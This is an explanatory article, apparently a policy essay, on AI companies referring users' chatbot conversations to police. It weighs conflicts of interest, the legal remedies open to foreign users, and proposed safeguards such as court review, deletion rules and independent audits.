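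The press covered at least three reports that Anthropic made to police in the second half of 2026, two of them about threats against Anthropic. That is too few to show that the company reports threats against itself more quickly, and journalists may find those cases more interesting. The gap between Friday and Tuesday suggests no special haste.

The company still has a conflict of interest because it reads the messages, decides whether they are serious and is also the possible victim. US law gives it more freedom to disclose threats to its own property. Constantin reports that Anthropic's privacy policy also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". Brinsa objects that Anthropic hasn't published who makes the decision, how fast or by what threshold, though he doesn't think it should have kept quiet in August.

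AI companies do have reason to be afraid. Days after the August messages, a man in the lobby of Anthropic's offices warned that an executive was going to be killed, and guards stopped him. OpenAI also locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. The suspect had been an organizer with the protest group Stop AI.

That background makes mistakes more likely and more understandable. Many people who dislike AI companies use their chatbots, and some will express that dislike rudely. A company that reads a protester's private conversations for signs of danger could easily learn about his next demonstration. Anthropic could give threats against itself to reviewers who don't work with its security staff, apply the same threshold it uses for threats against others, and count these reports separately. None of this would delay a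 call to the police if the company did it routinely.

### What a user abroad can do about it

A user may never find out that OpenAI has referred them to police on its own initiative, because the company's promise to notify users covers only government demands for data. No judge has to approve the referral, before or after.

A user in South Korea could in theory sue in the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011, in *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft*, that the Stored Communications Act, which protects stored emails, also protects foreigners whose messages are stored there. Even if the Act covers chatbots, he would have to overcome the company's good-faith defense, which is strong if a reviewer honestly took his joke seriously. The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches is unlikely to help him, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that it did not protect a foreigner's home abroad.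 Users of OpenAI's Irish company have better options because they can complain to a data protection regulator at home and seek compensation under European law.

Excluding evidence helps only people who face charges, and even they may fail to get it excluded. The ACLU's *New York Court Decision Highlights Yet Another Shortcoming* describes a ruling in which the judge found no real emergency but let prosecutors use the phone data, because the Stored Communications Act doesn't provide for excluding evidence. The judge also held that the Constitution did not protect phone location data. The Supreme Court has since ruled otherwise, so an American defendant would have a better chance of getting such data excluded today.

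The public can't judge the system either. OpenAI claims its referrals are "disrupting violent plots". Rijo found that it supported this with links to two news reports, one of them about the Brazilian farmer who denies planning to kill his son. Two cases are weak evidence for a claim about more than 200 referrals in a quarter. Defenders can fairly reply that details might identify victims or teach attackers what to avoid writing, but a count of how many referrals led to a visit, an arrest or nothing would not carry those risks.

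### Comparing the safeguards

All the main proposals take effect after police receive the data, so none needs to slow an emergency response. The table shows what each would have done for the man in Namyangju.

| Safeguard | Existing example | What it would have done for him | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court review within days | California requires police to apply to a court within three days of an emergency disclosure | Nothing, unless the rule also covered referrals | A US court can't supervise foreign police |
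| Counts by country | Apple's figures on emergency requests | Added one to a published total for South Korea | A total doesn't show which reports were mistakes |
| Deletion | EU police must delete data or restrict its use if a judge refuses approval after an emergency | Removed his messages from police files once they ruled out danger | Police lose a warning sign if he makes another threat |
| Limits on other uses | The US-UK agreement restricts passing data to other countries | Kept his chats out of unrelated investigations | Hard to enforce in another country |
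| Independent audit | The inspector general's review of the FBI | Let an outsider check Anthropic's decision and the eight-day delay | The auditor needs access to both company and police records |

Court review would be the strongest protection against false claims by police. Colorado gives officers 48 hours to seek a court order, and Indiana gives them 72. Wessler wants Congress to add prompt notice to the user, exclusion of illegally obtained evidence and a right to sue. The Seattle Police Department's *Locating a Cell Phone During an Emergency* suggests that police can accept closer supervision. It requires a sergeant to review the paperwork, and some cases go into a monthly report to the county office that administers the courts.

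An American statute can't easily bind police in another country, but a provider has some leverage. It could answer a foreign emergency request on condition that a local judge or prosecutor confirms it within three days, and treat that police force's later requests with more suspicion if neither does. This would work poorly in countries where judges approve whatever the police want.

Limits on how police reuse disclosed chats matter more as detectives learn what chats contain. According to *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 环球时报, Korean police used a suspect's questions to ChatGPT about mixing drugs and alcohol as evidence of intent in a serial killing. The report also cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 12 American court cases in two years that used chatbot conversations as evidence. If police can keep whatever an emergency disclosure contains,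 they have a reason to describe more cases as emergencies. A sensible rule would let them use the data for the threat itself and require a warrant for anything else. Chats that reveal a different serious crime, such as child abuse, are a harder case, because most people would want an exception and police could apply it too broadly.

If police delete a conversation, an auditor can't review it. One solution is to move the messages out of police databases as soon as officers rule out danger and keep a sealed copy for the auditor for a fixed period, such as a year.

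For referrals, an independent audit looks the most useful of the five. An auditor could read a random sample of reported conversations, along with some that reviewers decided not to report, and compare them with what police found. Auditing 20 percent of 800 referrals a year would mean reading 160 conversations, which a small team could manage. Companies may object that reviewers who expect criticism will hesitate to call the police. Including unreported cases should reduce that problem, because the auditor would also criticize reviewers who failed to report a real threat.
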